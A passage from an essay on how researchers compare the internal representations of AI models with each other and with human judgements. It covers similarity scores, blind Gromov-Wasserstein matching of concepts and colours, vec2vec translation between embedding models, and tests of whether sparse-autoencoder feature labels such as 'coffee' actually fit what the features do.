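Shuffling the pairs tests whether two systems agree more than unrelated systems would, but not whether they learned to agree. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for the same models with random, untrained weights.

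Width could inflate both figures, but neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Chance would give about 0.006 for five neighbours among 800 problems. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the observed similarity comes from architecture, and that training makes models less similar. The inputs presumably contribute too, since two problems with many words in common are likely to produce similar states in almost any network, even an untrained one.

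Pairs of networks with random weights scored higher than pairs of trained networks. On most theories, an untrained network doesn't refer to anything, because no learning has given its states a function. This makes it harder to treat a high score as evidence of shared reference.

The finding affects some comparisons more than others. If two language models read the same text, similarities in the text can carry over to their internal states. A vision model receives pixels and a language model receives words, so their agreement about which items are neighbours is better evidence that learning has picked up something common to pictures and descriptions. The finding also matters less for Laakso and Cottrell's networks, whose hidden states differed greatly from the inputs.

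Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), though in mathematics the order was reversed (0.76 for failed problems and 0.89 for solved ones). They argue that this goes against the Platonic hypothesis, which suggests that models should be most alike where they are right about reality. These averages are higher than the overall 0.612, perhaps partly because each covers fewer problems and a different selection of layers. The most extreme average, 0.912, is for the five problems that every model solved, but such a score means very little with only five inputs and thousands of units.

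Similar states didn't always lead to similar processing either. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's state could be used to predict whether its answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after that. A decoder trained on one model to predict whether answers would be correct was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. The models may therefore share some information that they hardly use, although the removal would have missed anything a linear decoder can't find.

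### Why alignment leaves content open

Landau and Keren argue that even genuine alignment wouldn't show what models represent. Alignment scores show that two systems organise their inputs in similar ways, but not why a state that responds to dogs, and occasionally to badly lit horses, should represent dogs and count as mistaken about the horses. Like Williams, Landau and Keren also want evidence that later processing uses the states and that this use helps explain the model's successes and failures.

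They accept that convergence could support a more modest claim, that different models learn a similar statistical model of whatever produces their data. They object to inferring from this that the models represent the structure of one reality.

Landau and Keren also take the work of Gröger and colleagues as a sign that their worry matters in practice, because larger models offer more chances for accidental alignment. But accidental alignment is a separate problem, because shuffling the pairs can correct for it and the agreement that remains is still compatible with more than one content. Even if two image models gave each of the 200 photographs the same neighbours, it would still be open whether placing the plush toy among the cats was a mistake.

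Either way, the two models might well represent the same thing, as two frogs with the same wiring presumably do. Landau and Keren's argument is therefore stronger against claims about what models represent than against claims that they represent the same thing. How the systems got their states matters for the second kind of claim. Two image models with the same training have little that could make their contents differ, but a vision model and a language model have more, since training shaped one's states to deal with images and the other's to predict text.

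### The experimenter supplies the pairing

All these scores depend on a list that pairs inputs in one system with inputs in the other, because the two sets of distances can't be lined up without it. In the colour networks, each pair was two encodings of the same sample. In the Platonic comparisons, each pair is an image and its caption.

The correlation between the distances in the invented networks X and Y depends on the pairing. With the correct pairs, it is 1. If someone pairs red in X with blue in Y, and blue in X with red in Y, the distances for Y become 15, 12 and 9, and the correlation is −1, even though neither network has changed.

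As with anchors, researchers know that both members of a pair concern the same thing from a source other than the distances. If Ana and a model look at the same photograph of a cat, the experimenter already knows that both states come from the same animal, and learns from a high score only that the two states have similar relations to other states. Whether researchers could recover the pairs from the distances alone is a separate question.

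The paired items are usually single images or sentences, but "cat" is a general term. Suppose two systems place a house cat at 0, a civet at 6 and a sofa at 10 on the same line. One counts everything below 5 as a cat, and the other counts everything below 7. The two systems get a perfect score on all the similarity measures, but they disagree about whether the civet is a cat.

### What high and low scores license

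A high score that exceeds the scores for both shuffled pairs and untrained networks justifies a claim about internal use, namely that the systems have learned to arrange these particular inputs in similar ways. If the score measures neighbour overlap, the claim covers only which inputs are closest to each other. Evidence that later processing depends on the arrangement would show a more substantial similarity in use. To establish shared reference, researchers also need other facts, such as what the systems learned from and what counted as success. The score can't replace those facts, because Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would match perfectly.

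A low score doesn't show that two systems refer to different things. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layers, or a measure that requires equal distances when the systems agree only on which items are neighbours. The systems may also give different weights to the same properties, as the person and the model did with the four rocks. Even when a low score reflects a real difference in use, the systems can still refer to the same things, as blind and sighted people seem to even though they sorted animals by colour very differently.

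## Matching two sets of concepts without known pairs

The similarity scores all relied on known pairs. Unsupervised alignment is a harder test. Researchers hide the pairs, try to recover them from the distances between concepts within each system, and then count how many they got right.

Two systems can get a high similarity score and still fail this test. Suppose both place animals far from vehicles but arrange the animals differently. The correlation between their distances will be high because the large distances between the groups dominate it, but we can't tell from the distances which animal is the cat.

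Two sets of *n* concepts can be matched one-to-one in *n*! ways, which is 3,628,800 for ten concepts and about 10¹⁴⁴ for 93. A random matching gets one pair right on average for any *n*, so its expected accuracy is 1/*n*.

### Whether more accurate matchings fit better

This idea of matching whole systems of concepts owes much to *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019). Roads and Love wanted to know how children learn so many names with so little explicit teaching. They reasoned that a concept should relate to other concepts in similar ways in what people see and in what people say. For example, rabbits, foxes and grass tend to appear together in both pictures and conversations. A child who had seen many things and heard many words might then match the two sets without anyone pointing to each thing and naming it.

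They built one system of concepts from text, another from images and a third from sound recordings. For most of the analysis, the image and sound systems relied on labels that people had attached to the images and recordings. They scored each matching by treating its pairs as known and applying representational similarity analysis with a Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the similarities. They call this score the alignment correlation. They then tested whether more accurate matchings have higher alignment correlations.

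| Number of concepts (text and images) | Correlation between accuracy and alignment correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

When there are few concepts, a wrong matching often scores higher than the correct one, because each concept has fewer relations that can distinguish it from the others. Roads and Love measure this by alignment strength, which is 1 if no wrong matching scores higher than the correct one and 0 if all of them do. For ten concepts, it averaged 0.50 with text and images, and 0.61 when they added sound. Small sets of words that children learn early also had higher alignment strength than random sets of the same size (0.65 against 0.53). Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the alignment correlation by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups.

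These results show that the distances contain useful information, but not that a learner could find the right matching. Roads and Love sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy and did not run a blind search. With ten concepts, only 45 matchings have exactly two errors, while 1,334,961 have every pair wrong, so a blind search would mostly try matchings that are nearly useless. With 59 concepts, even if only one wrong matching in a billion scored higher than the correct one, about 10⁷¹ wrong matchings would do so. Most of these would probably be nearly right, but the search would still have to find them.

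### How Gromov-Wasserstein alignment works

Gromov-Wasserstein alignment is a method for carrying out such a search. Let *D*_ij be the distance between items *i* and *j* in one system, and *D′*_kl the distance between items *k* and *l* in the other. A coupling *T* is a table of weights, in which *T*_ik is the share of item *i* that goes to item *k*. With *n* items in each system, every row and every column adds up to 1/*n*. The method looks for the coupling that minimises

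> Σ (*D*_ij − *D′*_kl)² *T*_ik *T*_jl, summed over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*.

If the coupling matches *i* to *k* and *j* to *l*, the distance between *i* and *j* should be about the same as the distance between *k* and *l*. Each term is the squared difference between those distances, weighted by how strongly the coupling matches both pairs.

Suppose one system represents a cat, a dog and a car, with distances of 2 between cat and dog, 7 between cat and car, and 6 between dog and car. Another has three unlabeled items, with distances of 6 between P and Q, 8 between P and R, and 3 between Q and R. If we match cat to R, dog to Q and car to P, the distances differ by 1, 1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, and weights each count by 1/3 × 1/3, so the total is 4/9, or about 0.44.

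| Cat, dog and car go to | Total |
|---|---|
| R, Q, P | 0.44 |
| Q, R, P | 1.33 |
| P, Q, R | 5.78 |
| Q, P, R | 8.00 |
| P, R, Q | 10.22 |
| R, P, Q | 11.56 |

The second-best matching only swaps the cat and the dog. A coupling can also split an item among several others, but splitting all three evenly gives 18.81, which is worse than any one-to-one matching.

Large sets have too many possible matchings to check them all, so the algorithm starts from a random coupling and changes it in small steps until no small step lowers the total. The result may be a local optimum, which is better than every coupling close to it but not the best overall. Suppose a coupling sends all the animals to vehicles and all the vehicles to animals. Correcting only the cat would put it far from the dog, which still goes to a vehicle, so the total would rise. To lower the total, the algorithm would have to correct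 many items together.

Researchers therefore repeat the search from many random starts. They also add a term that favours spread-out couplings, which makes the search smoother, and try different weights for it. They keep the solution with the lowest total, calculated without the extra term. Nothing guarantees that this is the best coupling, or that the best coupling is the correct one.

### Human judgements of objects and 27 networks

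The largest set of human judgements in these studies covers 1,854 objects. People saw photographs of three objects at a time and picked the odd one out, making 4.7 million choices in total. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, used these choices to estimate how different people find the objects. They compared these estimates with the distances between the same objects in the final layers of 27 image networks, which fall into five groups.

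- Six learned to predict labels that people had given to images (supervised learning).
- Five learned from images alone (self-supervised learning). Four of these used contrastive methods, which train a network to give similar states to altered copies of the same image. The other learned to fill in hidden parts of images.
- Five learned from images alone and then from labels.
- Eight were versions of CLIP, trained on images with captions.
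- Three had random weights and no training.

Takahashi and colleagues found little difference between the types of training when they used the known pairs. Distances in most supervised and self-supervised networks correlated with the human distances at about 0.4, and those in CLIP networks at about 0.5. The differences were much larger with unsupervised alignment, which doesn't use those pairs. The best CLIP network correctly matched 26.2% of the 1,854 objects, or about 486, compared with about 0.05% expected by chance, while one of the contrastive networks matched none.

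Takahashi and colleagues ran 500 searches for each comparison and report both the solution with the lowest total and the one with the most correct matches, whatever its total.

| Training | Objects, lowest total | Objects, most accurate | Categories, lowest total | Categories, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | chance | 1.46% at best | about 15% (chance) | about 25% for contrastive networks |
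| Human labels, with or without earlier training on images only | chance to about 10% | about 10% for most | chance to over 40% | over 40% for most |
| CLIP | chance to 26.2% | about 10% for most, at least 26.2% for the best | chance to about 50% | over 40% for most |

Only the solution with the lowest total is a blind result, because picking the most accurate one requires knowing the correct pairs. Takahashi and colleagues report both because accuracy can jump between solutions with similar totals. They also calculated how well the best of 500 random matchings would do, which is the right comparison for the most accurate solution. For many networks that had learned from labels or captions, the solution with the lowest total was no better than chance. The search had found another with about 10% of its matches correct, but it could not be identified from the distances alone.

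They describe the best self-supervised network's 1.46% accuracy as chance level. That seems too strict, because the network matched 27 of 1,854 objects correctly, and the best of 500 random matchings would usually get about five. Still, 27 is very few.

A category match is much easier than an object match, because an object only has to be matched with something in the same broad category, such as animals, tools or vehicles. A cat matched with a horse counts as correct. Takahashi and colleagues used 20 categories, but chance is well above one in twenty, presumably because the categories differ in size. About half of the objects in the best CLIP networks were matched to the right category, roughly twice as many as were matched to the right object. Some of the similarity between these networks and people is therefore only that both group animals with animals and tools with tools.

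A network may have the human categories even when matching fails to pair them correctly. When Takahashi and colleagues sorted each network's states into clusters, the clusters in contrastive networks agreed with the human categories about as well as those in supervised networks. A network can evidently separate animals from vehicles even if the distances between its states don't reveal which group is which.

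Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language is important for giving networks a fine-grained, human-like arrangement of objects. The results fit this, but the networks also differed in design and training images, and the study couldn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of language. The odd-one-out task may also favour networks that learned from words, because it encourages people to judge by what things are and not just by how they look. The CLIP networks that stood out in the blind results were not those with the most training data, so luck in the search may also have mattered.

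### Colours

Colours are an easier case, with fewer items and more detailed human data for each pair. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably red-green colour-blind, to rate how different two colours look. No participant rated more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs of the 93 colours, so the researchers combined the ratings of 128 people at a time and matched groups instead of individuals. They repeated this 20 times with different groups.

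| Groups | Correlation in one example, with known pairs | Correct match | Correct colour among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Reds and greens are close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the others. Kawakita and colleagues think this local difference probably prevented a match, even though the overall arrangements were similar.

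They treat a structural match as necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not sufficient. The philosopher Keith Allen argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that someone could see every colour differently while the relations between colours stayed the same. The matches count against a simple swap of red and green, because human colour similarities seem too irregular for such a swap to leave them unchanged. But the matches can't rule out entirely different experiences with the same arrangement.

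Reference is a separate question from experience. Colour-blind people, like the blind participants who sorted animals by colour, presumably refer to the same colours as everyone else, so the failed match reflects a difference in use rather than reference.

An earlier study, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023), used the same 93 colours to compare people with the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers gave the models pairs of hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on a screen, and the models rated how different the colours were on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers also calculated distances between the colours in RGB and LAB, two standard systems for describing colours by three numbers.

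| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation with known pairs | Correct match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Distances in LAB correlated with people's ratings nearly as well as GPT-4's ratings did, but their matching rate was close to chance. GPT-4's ratings therefore can't simply be distances in RGB or LAB, although a hex code is enough to calculate both.

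GPT-4's 91.4% is higher than the 51% for two groups of people, but the comparison with GPT-4 used the average ratings of all 426 participants with typical vision, which are much less noisy than the ratings of 128. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is closer to people than they are to one another. The result also concerns GPT-4's ratings, not its internal states, which the researchers couldn't examine. They note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models probably learned mostly from English text, which may have contributed to the match.

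### Matching images with text

In the colour study, people and models rated the same list of colours. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match systems that had learned from different kinds of material. For each category, they averaged a vision model's states for images and a language model's states for descriptions. They then looked for the one-to-one matching between the two sets of averages that best preserved the relations between categories, using 33 vision models, 27 language models and four datasets.

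Computer scientists call this a quadratic assignment problem. It is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is both fast and certain to find the best answer in every large case. Schnaus and colleagues report that even a leading commercial program fails on some problems with fewer than 30 categories. They wrote a more efficient algorithm that finds good matchings and calculates a lower limit on the total, which helps show how close a matching is to the best one.

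With ten categories, a computer can check all 3,628,800 possible matchings. Ramidi and Scharp report that accuracy reached 100% for some models. They also report that an image classifier built from blind matching, without any labelled images, got 51.1% right on a standard ten-category test, where guessing gets 10%.

But accuracy varied a lot with the choice of categories, and Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to select sets that are likely to match well. A perfect score on a selected set doesn't show how well the method would work on an arbitrary one. Schnaus and colleagues also found that the fit between vision and language models gets steadily worse as more of the true pairs are shuffled. The same happened with untrained networks, so training can't explain all of the similarity, as in Usama and Chang's comparison.

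The matching is also less blind than its name suggests, because the photographs of cats were already in one group and the descriptions of cats in another. The search only had to pair each group of photographs with a group of descriptions. It didn't have to form the category of cats or determine whether a civet belongs in it.

### Translating between text models

Some researchers train a network to translate one system's vectors into another's instead of matching two fixed lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors. They trained their method, vec2vec, on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million other passages.

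Vec2vec converts vectors from both models into a shared space and from there into either model's space. Its training combines four requirements.

- A second network learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return almost unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
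- The relations between pairs of vectors should stay the same after translation.

To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated vectors for new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates to each was the other model's vector for the same passage. They also compared the vectors without translation and tried several standard matching algorithms, including Gromov-Wasserstein.

| From one model to another | No translation | Best standard algorithm | Vec2vec |
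|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 0% | 82% |

The perfect score for GTE and Stella means little, because their vectors for the same passage were already close enough to match. The same is true of every pairing among GTE, Stella and E5. For the other 14 translations, the best standard algorithm, Gromov-Wasserstein, got almost nothing right, while vec2vec got between 82% and 100% right.

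The standard algorithms even had an easier task, since both of their lists came from the same passages. The structure that vec2vec used was there, but the search on 8,192 items didn't find it. A failed Gromov-Wasserstein alignment is therefore weak evidence that two systems differ in structure, including for the self-supervised image networks and the colour-blind participants. The evidence of a difference is stronger for the colour-blind participants, because the same method succeeded within each group and the groups' arrangements of reds and greens obviously differ.

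Vec2vec's accuracy in translating from GTR to E5 fell from 84% on passages like those used in training to 53% on tweets and 1% on patient records. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. They explain the successes with a version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis for networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. Since all of these models learned from human writing, the results don't show whether a system with a different kind of history would have the same structure.

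### What a correct match is evidence of

In all these studies, the experimenters count a match as correct if both items have the same label, photograph, hex code or passage of text. Suppose they asked people on Earth and Twin Earth to rate the similarity of liquids. They would count a match between H₂O and XYZ as correct because both are labeled "water".

Two sets can fit well without having the same subject, as the days of the week and the notes of the scale do. A useful control would be to measure how often sets about different subjects fit as well as sets about the same one. Even within one subject, a good fit can hide other differences. In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) aligned the responses of different higher visual areas in both mice and humans, although those areas may not have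 the same function.

Blind matching rules out coincidence much better than a similarity score does. GPT-4's ratings led to the right match for 85 of 93 colours, and a random matching has practically no chance of doing that, so something must explain why the two arrangements agree in such detail.

Ramidi and Scharp think a common source explains the match. Things that occur together in people's experience also tend to occur together in their texts, pictures and recordings, so systems trained on these materials acquire similar patterns. If this is right, a detailed match is good evidence that two systems have a common source. It is also evidence of shared reference, to the extent that the source connects both systems to the same things. But the source could be mainly other people's words. GPT-4 may have matched human judgements because it learned from what people have written about colours.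 This again raises the question about inherited reference, which is whether such learning is enough for GPT-4's own states to refer to colours.

A search can match concepts correctly even if they refer to nothing. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the word for "dragon" has much the same position in English as in Portuguese, close to the words for serpents and monsters, and that pictures of dragons have a similar position among other pictures. A search without known pairs could match the two words and the pictures correctly, even though dragons don't exist.

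Ramidi and Scharp nevertheless think matching can help a system find out what words refer to. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Bender and Koller argue that it would never understand a word like "coconut". Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could match its images to the islanders' words, and then work out what a coconut looks like without having seen one.

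This is a plausible account of how the octopus could learn what the islanders are talking about. But the islanders' word referred to coconuts before the octopus began matching, and Ramidi and Scharp assume that the octopus already knows what its own images stand for. The matching uses this knowledge to interpret the words, so it can't be what makes the images stand for anything.

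## Testing whether a model's internal features match human categories

Unlike the octopus, which already knew what its own images stood for, researchers have to find out what a model's states stand for. They usually look for a single feature that responds to one human category, such as cats, and then alter it to see how the model's output changes.

### How a feature gets its label

One method is to train a probe, a small and usually linear decoder, on a model's internal states. Researchers label inputs as cats or non-cats, record the state each input produces, and adjust the probe's weights until it can predict the labels from those states. The weights define a direction in the model's activity, which researchers treat as the "cat" feature. A probe can only find categories that researchers choose in advance.

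A sparse autoencoder works the other way round, finding features first and leaving the labels for later. Networks seem to pack more features into a layer than it has units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a state *h* as a weighted sum of directions,

> *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*_K*d*_K

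where *K* is much larger than the number of units in the layer. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises activity, so only a few of the weights *f* are above zero for any one input. Each direction, together with its weight, counts as a feature.

There are far too many of these features to label by hand. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that the largest autoencoder in a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic had about 34 million. A second language model therefore reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score. This procedure does not test how the feature affects the original model's output.

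Using the autoencoder also means assuming that a model's features are rarely active and combine by addition, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some representations may not fit this description. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, mention evidence that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles, rather than along single directions, and use those circles for modular arithmetic.

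### How a good-looking label can mislead

Suppose 1% of inputs show cats, and a feature fires on 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 show cats, and the feature fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 198 of the other 9,900, so only 95 of its 293 firings, or about 32%, are on cats.

Suppose a share *p* of inputs show cats, and a feature fires on a fraction *t* of those inputs and a fraction *f* of the rest. The share of its firings that are on cats is then *pt*/(*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), which depends heavily on how common cats are in the inputs.

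| Inputs that show cats | Firings that are on cats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Every row describes the same feature. It looks almost perfect when tested on equal numbers of cats and non-cats, but on ordinary inputs most of its firings are on things other than cats. When only 1% of inputs show cats, it would have to fire on no more than about one non-cat in 2,000 for 95% of its firings to be on cats.

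Examining only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly can hide its weaker responses to other things. If a feature responds most strongly to cats and weakly to everything else, its 20 most active inputs may all show cats. Ronge and colleagues quote Anthropic's own caution that low activations may include unrelated meanings.

A feature could still stand for cats even if only a small share of its firings are on cats. Similarly, a bird's alarm call can mean that there is a hawk even if most calls are false alarms, since fleeing unnecessarily is less harmful than getting eaten.

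### The disjunction problem

Suppose many of the 198 other inputs that set off the feature show small foxes at dusk. The feature might stand for cats, in which case its responses to the foxes are errors. It might stand for anything that is either a cat or a small fox at dusk, in which case those responses are correct. Or it might stand for a texture of blurred fur that both animals share. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever causes it, the feature represents those foxes too, and it can never misrepresent anything.

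The problem arises even without mistakes. As Landau and Keren explain, a dog affects someone's brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, and it isn't clear why the resulting state should represent the dog instead of the light or the image.

Fodor's own solution was that mistaken responses depend on correct ones, but not the reverse. Foxes set off the feature only because cats do. If cats stopped setting it off, foxes would too, but the model could learn to ignore foxes and still respond to cats. Researchers could test this by training one copy of the model to stop responding to foxes at dusk and another to stop responding to cats. On Fodor's view, the feature stands for cats if the first copy still responds to cats and the second no longer responds to foxes. The result would probably depend on how they retrained the copies, though. The test may also point to the texture instead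 of cats, because the model presumably responds to cats by responding to their fur. If it stopped responding to the fur, it would stop responding to cats, but it could learn to ignore cats and still respond to the same fur on a cushion.

Teleosemantic theories, developed by Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others, hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that its history of selection determines that function. In a network, training might play the role of natural selection. Researchers would then look at the training data instead of the finished model, and measure how much the feature reduced the model's errors on cats, foxes and other inputs. If responding to foxes never reduced errors, the feature's firings on foxes are mistakes.

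*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses the objection that histories of this kind leave content indeterminate. Cats and cat fur nearly always appeared together in the training pictures, so a feature that responded to either would have helped equally. The book also describes David Papineau's view that we should assign contents to whole beliefs and desires before their parts. On that view, a single feature is a poor place to start because it is at most part of a state such as the belief that there is a cat on the sofa.

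Nicholas Shea keeps the link between content and function but allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. He also gives more weight to what the rest of the system does with a state. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a newly formed swampman would have no settled contents, but thinks it would acquire them as feedback from its surroundings stabilised successful behaviour.

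Suppose a model controls a cat flap, and its training rewarded it for letting cats in and keeping foxes out. A researcher who follows Shea would check that the flap mechanism responds to the feature, that training kept the feature for this reason, and that the model succeeds because the feature usually matches the presence of a cat. If all three hold, letting in a fox is a failure, and the firing that caused it is an error. The texture is then just how the model detects cats. But as with the robot whose reward depended on live animals, this answer depends on the task.

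Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argued that clusters of activity patterns across a layer are what carry content in simple networks. If the same is true of larger models, a unit in a sparse autoencoder may not be the right thing to compare with a human category.

### The coffee feature and the coffin

Ronge and colleagues tested labelled features in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model with 32 layers. They used public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each layer. Their working definition was that a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output.

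A feature in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", did well on both counts. It responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though not to every specialist term, and it was more active in sentences more relevant to coffee. The researchers also steered the model, which means strengthening or suppressing a feature while the model writes. When they strengthened the coffee feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Suppressing the feature stopped the model from naming coffee as a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast.

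A feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature while the model continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. This sentence is a useful test because a coffee feature and a "coff" feature lead to different predictions about the effect of suppression.

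| If the feature stands for | Suppressing it should make the model |
|---|---|
| coffee | write about a coffin as before |
| coffee or coffins | avoid the subject of coffins |
| the letters "coff" | avoid the word but keep the subject |

Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used words such as "casket". This change fits the label about letters and neither of the other labels. It is only one example, but it makes sense in a layer so close to the output, where the model is about to produce its next piece of text.

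Other labels failed in similar ways. A "Morocco" feature responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to a photographer's exposure settings, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote about the "way a picture looks" instead of the exposure of an image. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Poison in a cup is something to drink, so this feature might stand for whatever someone is drinking, and that description might explain its behavior.

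Labels were also a poor guide to how features differed. Layer 18 had five coffee-related features, and the researchers chose ten terms to match each feature's label. Only two of the five lists activated their intended feature more strongly than the other four features, when random assignment would give one on average. Another feature in the model was labeled as being about climate change but was active on more than 96% of all pieces of text. If 1% of those pieces concerned climate change, at most about 1% of the feature's activations could be on topic.

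Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative survey, so their study shows that labels can be badly wrong, but not how often. They conclude that the "coff" and "mor" features refer to strings of letters, and that this undermines the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. This does count against trusting the labels, but a feature with a wrong label can still have determinate content, since "text containing the letters coff" has a clear extension, clearer than that of "cat".

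### What intervention adds to correlation

A feature can be active whenever a cat appears and still contribute little to the output. Suppose a model's tendency to write "purr" is 0.1 times the activity of its cat feature plus 0.9 times the activity of its whisker feature. In ordinary pictures, the two features rise and fall by the same amount, so someone who only observes them will predict that raising the cat feature by 1 raises the tendency by 1. If researchers raise the cat feature by 1 and hold the whisker feature fixed, the tendency rises by only 0.1.

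*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes a feature's association with a category from the effect of altering that feature, and finds that a stronger association need not mean a larger effect. The association is measured across natural inputs, where many things change at once, whereas an intervention changes one thing at a time.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt their criteria for a representation from Harding. A state must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. To test this, researchers take the state's activity on an input that has the property, swap it into the processing of an input that lacks it, and check whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having the property. For example, if a cat feature passes, swapping its activity from a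 picture of a cat into the processing of a picture of a sofa should make the model more likely to report a cat.

Even a perfect geometrical match doesn't guarantee the right effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how, in toy networks whose true features are known, an autoencoder can learn a direction that points exactly at a true feature and yet never activate it when that feature is present. A direction and its exact opposite also count as equally good matches on the usual measure, but forcing them on pushes the output in opposite ways. The remedy is to run two tests. The first removes a feature when it alone is active and checks that other outputs barely move. The second forces the feature on when it is absent.

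For a network that analyses neutrino data, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature causal only relative to one later part of the network, whose outputs belong to a particular task. Altering the feature must also have a large enough effect, which must be specific to the target concept and greater than the effect of altering matched control features. A feature that passes this test for one task could therefore fail it for another.

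Almost any strong push will change what a model writes, so steering experiments need controls. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered three small language models at many strengths and, as a control, also pushed them in random directions. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled as concerning the model's disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. If the label were right, strengthening the feature should have kept that figure high, but at the highest strength it fell to 0%. At half that strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner for a similarly labeled feature in Gemma-2-2B, where a moderate push in the negative direction made the model replace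 its disclaimers with a collective "we".

Someone who had tried only one steering strength could easily have confirmed the original label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label described what the feature does in one range of its activity, not across the whole range. Another interpretation is that strong steering puts a model into states it never reaches by itself, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of what the feature normally represents. Their data give this interpretation some support. Under some settings, standard checks found no broken text even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

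The researchers also suppressed three features together, with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at the same setting left recipes and car instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled some of them with placeholders, an effect no one would expect from the labels. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the model equally far in random directions.

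A feature's effect can also vary between contexts without being arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) borrows programming's distinction between a value and a pointer, which indicates where to find a value. A feature that works like a value might promote the same words everywhere, while one that works like a pointer might, for instance, cause later layers to reuse a name from earlier in the text, promoting "Ana" in one story and "Ben" in another. A researcher who expected the same words each time would wrongly conclude that the second feature had no consistent role.

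Interventions can help with the disjunction problem because they show how later processing uses a feature. If forcing the cat feature on makes a model write about purring and litter trays, and never about foxes or fur coats, the model uses the feature as a sign of cats. On theories like Shea's, that is a reason to count the dusk foxes as mistakes. This evidence isn't conclusive, since training might have kept the feature for some other reason.

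### Looking for the same feature in two models

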